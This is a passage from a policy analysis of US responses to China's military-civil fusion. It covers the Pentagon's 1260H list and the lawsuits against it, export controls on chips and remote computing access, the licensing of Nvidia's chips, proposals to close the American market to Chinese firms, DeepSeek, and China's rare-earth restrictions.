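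In 2023 the pair went further and proposed a rebuttable presumption that any fund or company raising money from party-linked sources was a risk. To rebut it, the fund or company would have to verify that the money did not support China's military modernization. Officials would not have to prove harm in a field where they have little information. But small venture funds would have to prove a negative about a foreign state, and most funds would probably refuse the money. President Trump showed similar suspicion in February 2025, when he directed agencies to restrict China-linked investment in technology and other strategic sectors, but his memorandum did not itself change the rules for limited partners.

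### The dispute over military-civil fusion

All these proposals assume that ties to military-civil fusion are a good indication that a company helps China's armed forces. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a January 2021 report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that American officials often described China's ambitions for fusion as if they were achievements. Private firms still had trouble entering a defense market dominated by state companies, and many had little wish to try.

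Some of the evidence in *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion* is open to this criticism. Picarsic and de La Bruyère cite CRRC's promise in its 2018 annual report to carry out the fusion strategy, but a Chinese state company has good reason to repeat official slogans whatever it does in practice. They also count Boston's purchase of CRRC subway cars as a possible source of leverage, because the city could come to depend on the company for parts. They have firmer evidence for other companies, such as China Communications Construction, which built artificial islands in the South China Sea and signed an agreement with a naval command to work on military facilities.

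The Pentagon has not become more cautious in describing military-civil fusion. In a June 2026 press release, quoted in the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, it said that fusion supports military modernization by "ensuring" the armed forces' access to technology from seemingly civilian companies and universities. The dispute is over whether China can ensure that access.

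### The list in 2026

The Section 1260H list had 134 entries in 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. In February 2026 the Pentagon released a longer version, then withdrew it without explanation. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the June list added 65 entities, 48 of them subsidiaries of companies already listed, and removed 10. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* put the new total at 188. Several companies that the pair had written about are on the list, including Hesai, Innolight and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

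A listing now has legal consequences, mostly in government purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies or firms they control, and a ban on buying their products through third parties follows a year later. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected the first ban to have limited immediate effect, given the kinds of companies on the list (*Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*, Cleary Trade Watch, 2026). A carmaker such as BYD, for example, does little business with the Pentagon.

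The Pentagon has also partly answered the complaint about method. Its June notice gives a legal ground for each company, though not the evidence behind it. Many of the grounds are broad. CATL, the battery maker, is listed for its affiliations with the industry ministry and with the agency that holds the state's shares in companies. For Hesai and others, the Pentagon cites the title "Little Giant", which the industry ministry gives to promising specialist firms. *Commanding Heights* had pointed readers to a study of this program, although that does not show the Pentagon got the idea there. China has thousands of Little Giants, so the title does little to separate the important targets from the rest, as the pair's ranking was meant to do.

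Weak explanations have hurt the Pentagon in court from the start. It based its listing of the phone maker Xiaomi partly on an award to the company's founder. Xiaomi won an injunction in March 2021, and the Pentagon agreed to remove the company from the list that May. Hesai sued in 2024 but lost at first, when a district judge upheld its listing in July 2025.

The courts have been more demanding in 2026. WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company added in June, obtained a court order in August. The Pentagon removed it in November but kept the right to list it again, according to Zhang (2026), *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The judge found that officials had confused the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's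 Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), on the blog Bureaucracy Times. A fund can put a tenth of its money into a large company and still own almost none of that company. Anyone tracing ownership as Picarsic traced Lier's has to keep these two shares separate.

The drone maker DJI won a partial victory in August, when an appeals court held that the lower court had "erred by relying only on the unclassified record" (Chu 2026, *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing*, citing Reuters). DJI stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

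CXMT sued the same month. A compliance lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) expects the case to test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-assets agency are enough to list a company. If they are not, the Pentagon will need evidence about what each company does, and a shorter list would be easier to defend.

### Reorganizing the government

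Producing such evidence takes staff and information that the Pentagon may not have. *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion* calls for a permanent Pentagon program to study fusion and issue regular public and classified updates. Picarsic and de La Bruyère want the government to give this monitoring the same priority as CFIUS's investment reviews and the Commerce Department's export controls. They also want the work coordinated, since each agency sees only part of a company's activity, as the differing treatment of CAEP shows. They suggest coordinating it through the National Security Council or "a novel bureaucratic construct" for technological and economic competition with China.

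They say almost nothing more about the new body and do not specify who would lead it, what budget it would have, or whether it could overrule the Commerce Department on licences. Its effect on policy would depend on these details. Their plans for alternative suppliers are a little more concrete. They would direct public funding to trusted companies through existing Pentagon programs, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for military use.

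The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which heard from Picarsic in 2021, later set out a much fuller plan for a new agency. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) asks Congress to consider merging the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Treasury's sanctions office, and the State and Defense Department offices that work on export controls. The merged agency would have law-enforcement powers and direct access to intelligence, and would report to one cabinet member or to the President. The Commission argues that no one is accountable for stopping evasion because authority is currently divided.

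Picarsic and de La Bruyère, like the Commission, objected to scattered authority, but they wanted to coordinate existing agencies in studying Chinese military companies, whereas the Commission wants to merge offices into a single agency that enforces export controls and sanctions. The Commission does not name CFIUS, which is central to the pair's investment proposals, among the offices to be merged. It leaves Congress to decide where the new agency would sit in the government, and expects the merger to take several years. The Commission also recommends a separate finance body that could buy stakes in American manufacturers, guarantee purchases and set minimum prices for goods threatened by unfair competition. These powers would give the government far stronger means of creating alternative suppliers than the programs the pair cited in 2021.

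## Chips and AI: sector-wide controls and a closed market

The Pentagon's list limits what the US military may buy from a Chinese company, but it does not stop Americans from selling to one, as export controls do. In 2023 Picarsic and de La Bruyère wanted these controls to cover whole fields of technology instead of named companies. By 2025 they had come to think that closing the American market to Chinese firms was more important than guarding American technology.

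### CXMT and the problem of replacements

*Commanding Heights*, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies published in July 2023, uses ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) as its main example for export controls. The company makes DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. It began in 2016 as the "506 Project", with about 54 billion yuan from the city of Hefei. The central government's chip fund also backed the project, and leaders of the chipmaker SMIC contributed expertise. CXMT started mass production in 2019, and its customers and partners came to include Huawei, DJI and the camera maker Hikvision.

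Washington put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 but left CXMT off. Picarsic and de La Bruyère call this firm-by-firm approach "whack-a-mole", since another firm can replace a listed one. They say listed firms also often keep operating. SMIC had record revenue in 2022, and Huawei's investment arm and chip subsidiary gained access to new chip materials with military uses. Picarsic and de La Bruyère would use China's industrial plans to choose which fields to control, as they would for investment limits.

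CXMT's history supports the argument about replacements better than the testimony does. According to China Money Network's *Chinese Memory-Chip Company Navigates US Restrictions and Global Competition* (2026), the downfall of Fujian Jinhua, a rival memory project that came under American pressure, helped CXMT secure funding, and CXMT learned from it where the limits of US policy lay. By July 2026 CXMT ranked fourth in the world memory market and planned to raise $4.4 billion by selling shares.

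One advantage of choosing technologies from China's plans is that the plans show what Beijing values. But they are very broad. Made in China 2025 includes ships, railway equipment and farm machinery, so controls on all its fields would cover a great deal of ordinary trade. Beijing could also stop publishing its priorities. It largely dropped the plan's name from public statements after American complaints in 2018.

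CXMT is still not on the Entity List. It is on the Pentagon's list and is suing the Pentagon, arguing that its chips follow a standard civilian specification (Tom's Hardware, *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*). The Trump administration held off on adding CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*). By 12 November 2026, the government had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. That day, Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the Commerce Department to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology.

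### What the chip rules cover

The United States had already adopted sector-based controls on chips nine months before the 2023 testimony. Rules issued in October 2022 required a licence to export AI chips above a set performance level to any buyer in China. They also required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer, and restricted how Americans could help those factories. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the threshold to cover them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List.

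The equipment rule could restrict CXMT's more advanced production without naming the company, yet CXMT became the world's fourth-largest memory maker. It might have grown faster without the rule, but its rise still counts against the 2023 argument that export controls were weak mainly because they focused on named companies.

A September 2025 rule tried to repair the Entity List rather than replace it, by automatically extending its restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. This would stop a listed company from buying through a majority-owned subsidiary. But the control is still entity-based, so it would not cover a rival with no listed owner, such as CXMT, or a subsidiary in which listed companies held 49 percent. The Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion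 of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The rule closest to the pair's 2023 proposal took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been able to rent computing power from data centers abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on,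 but it exempts many American-owned buyers.

This control covers a new Chinese firm from its first day because it depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. Unlike the 2023 proposal, it defines the field by a level of chip performance that American officials chose, rather than by China's list of priorities.

Congress has also worked on sector-based measures. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over the use of controlled technology through the cloud. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.

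### Licences for Nvidia's chips

The government also made exceptions to some of the rules it was tightening. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, and three months later let sales resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After meeting Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

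AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a Commerce official told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

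Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, although the Pentagon added some buyers only after their licences had cleared.

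These approvals show a limit of sector-based controls. Such controls block sales by default, but once the government grants licences, officials must again judge companies one by one. They need to know which buyers serve China's armed forces, and they can come under pressure to approve sales. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people, that the official in charge of export controls had pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The pair's 2023 testimony does not address how officials should decide on exceptions.

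### "Protecting the American market"

In her July 2025 testimony, de La Bruyère asked Washington to shift from protecting American technology to "protecting the American market". One of her examples is TuSimple, a self-driving truck company founded in 2015 with Chinese money and offices in China and the United States. Its American presence helped it raise funds and find partners, and its technology and data ultimately reached China. Export controls on chips would not have prevented this, because TuSimple developed the technology inside the United States.

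The proposals would broadly limit what Chinese firms may do in the American market. The limits would cover direct and indirect investment, joint ventures, technology licensing, and any equipment or software that could give China access to American data. To stop firms from hiding behind shell companies, the rules would use a Commerce Department definition that includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary". Officials would start from a presumption of refusal. The government would still protect some technology, mainly military research and government-funded work. It would check who receives federal research money and have the power to take it back.

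American companies would have to choose between the two markets. A company would lose federal contracts and tax credits if it did any of the following:

- kept data, research, development or production in China
- invested in Chinese entities
- maintained technology licensing deals with them

This would amount to decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment and supply-chain ties between two economies.

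In return, the government would help companies produce at home. De La Bruyère proposes more domestic energy and raw materials, lighter regulation and a skilled workforce. AI companies would get access to training data and computing power. She would also make it easier for technology companies to merge or form alliances so that they could match the size of Chinese competitors. That could bring economies of scale, but it could also leave American customers with fewer suppliers and higher prices.

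The closest existing policy is the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, issued in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, it bars the sale of new passenger cars with Chinese or Russian software for communications or automated driving. The ban extends to communications hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control may not sell connected cars in the United States even if they build them there. The rule is sector-based and uses the broad definition of foreign control that de La Bruyère recommends.

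The connected-vehicles rule is much narrower than her plan. It covers one product and a specific danger, that a foreign government could collect data from cars or interfere with them. Carmakers also had time to find new suppliers. De La Bruyère's penalties would apply to a drug company with a laboratory in Shanghai or a computer maker with a factory in Chengdu, whatever it made there. She sets no minimum size or transition period. The government would also hurt itself if it could no longer buy products it needs, so a workable version would require exceptions. Companies would lobby for them, as they have for chip licences.

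### DeepSeek and the value of chips

The move toward market protection was strongly influenced by DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose low-cost AI model surprised American companies in January 2025. In the Hinrich Foundation's *What DeepSeek taught us about the gaps in US tech strategy* (2025), Picarsic and de La Bruyère argue that DeepSeek matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, using chips that complied with US export controls. They conclude that the controls have not materially slowed China and have pushed its firms toward cheaper methods. They still see controls as a useful way to burden a rival, but no longer as the main defense.

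The paper extends to AI their general thesis about applying technology. De La Bruyère calls uses in particular industries "the real reward of AI". The pair therefore want Washington to put more effort into energy, minerals and industrial capacity. They saw signs of this change in Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend about $500 billion on data centers.

Others drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) found that the company had used its hardware efficiently but still needed highly sophisticated chips, and that it had exploited gaps and delays in the controls. The technology executive Dmitri Alperovitch argued that DeepSeek could not have trained its model without Nvidia chips, some of them from the black market. The Internet Governance Project's *deepseek disruption* (2025) quotes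 him to criticize his support for controls. DeepSeek reported training the model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 threshold. The case therefore shows that a badly drawn control failed, but it is weaker evidence that a tight one would fail.

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones, but they were the strongest that anyone could download and run. Those who see chips as decisive would expect this lag, though other American advantages could also explain it. But the lag is small after four years of controls, and free models can spread quickly, which fits the pair's argument. To show that China is winning in applications, they would need evidence of how widely companies use Chinese models and how much they gain from them. A lag of some months matters little if the gains come from putting AI into factories and offices,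 but a great deal if the leading models speed up the development of their successors.

The pair's emphasis on applying AI is a reason to care about chips. A company needs chips to run a model for millions of users as well as to train it, so a shortage limits how widely China can apply AI. Sellers' requests to send 3.4 million American chips to China suggest that demand there remained strong, even if they asked to send more than they expected to deliver. De La Bruyère accepts that computing power matters, since she proposes that the government help American AI companies obtain it.

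In the DeepSeek paper, Picarsic and de La Bruyère treat AI as a contest between countries. They do not discuss dangers from AI systems themselves, such as accidents or a loss of human control, or whether faster deployment would increase those dangers.

### Lost sales, Chinese substitutes and rare earths

Critics of restrictions argue that American companies need Chinese sales to pay for research. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Before the restrictions tightened in October 2023, China and the other places they covered provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. AI spending elsewhere has since grown so fast that Nvidia depends on China much less. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the autumn of 2026 equaled about 4 percent of its total revenue in the same quarter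 a year earlier. A company with slower growth and more of its business in China would find it harder to absorb the loss of Chinese sales.

Controls may also give Chinese suppliers customers they could not otherwise win. By the time the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated the home market, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American controls are only part of the reason, because Beijing had long wanted to be self-sufficient and was allowing H200 imports only case by case. CXMT also gained from China's own restrictions on its American competitor Micron. Allowing more American chip sales would slow the shift to Chinese chips only as far as Beijing let Chinese companies buy the American ones.

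China's restrictions on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, raise the most serious objection because they caused immediate harm. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers halted production for lack of parts. On 9 October, nine days after Washington published its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced wider controls that would also have covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year as part of a trade truce.

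The United States and China have since extended parts of the truce for short periods. When the United States prolonged its suspension of the subsidiaries rule in November 2026, China suspended its controls on 16 American entities for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China will also keep its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The truce has not covered everything, and in June 2026 China barred exports of goods with military uses to ten more American entities, according to Hsiao's *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* (2026).

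This episode supports the pair's analysis, since Beijing used its control of supply much as they had warned. It also makes their proposal riskier, because excluding Chinese firms from much of the American market could provoke a stronger response than the rule about subsidiaries did.

De La Bruyère accepts that her restrictions "will incur short-term costs" and says the government must make it profitable to invest and produce in the United States. In the Hinrich Foundation paper, she and Picarsic also warn that protecting the American market could set off a spiral of trade barriers and put pressure on US trading partners. They want allies to share the cost of new mines, energy and factories, but do not estimate the size or duration of the costs. New mines and refineries take years to build, while Beijing can withhold export licences at once. The United States would therefore need other sources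 of rare earths before it imposed the broadest restrictions.
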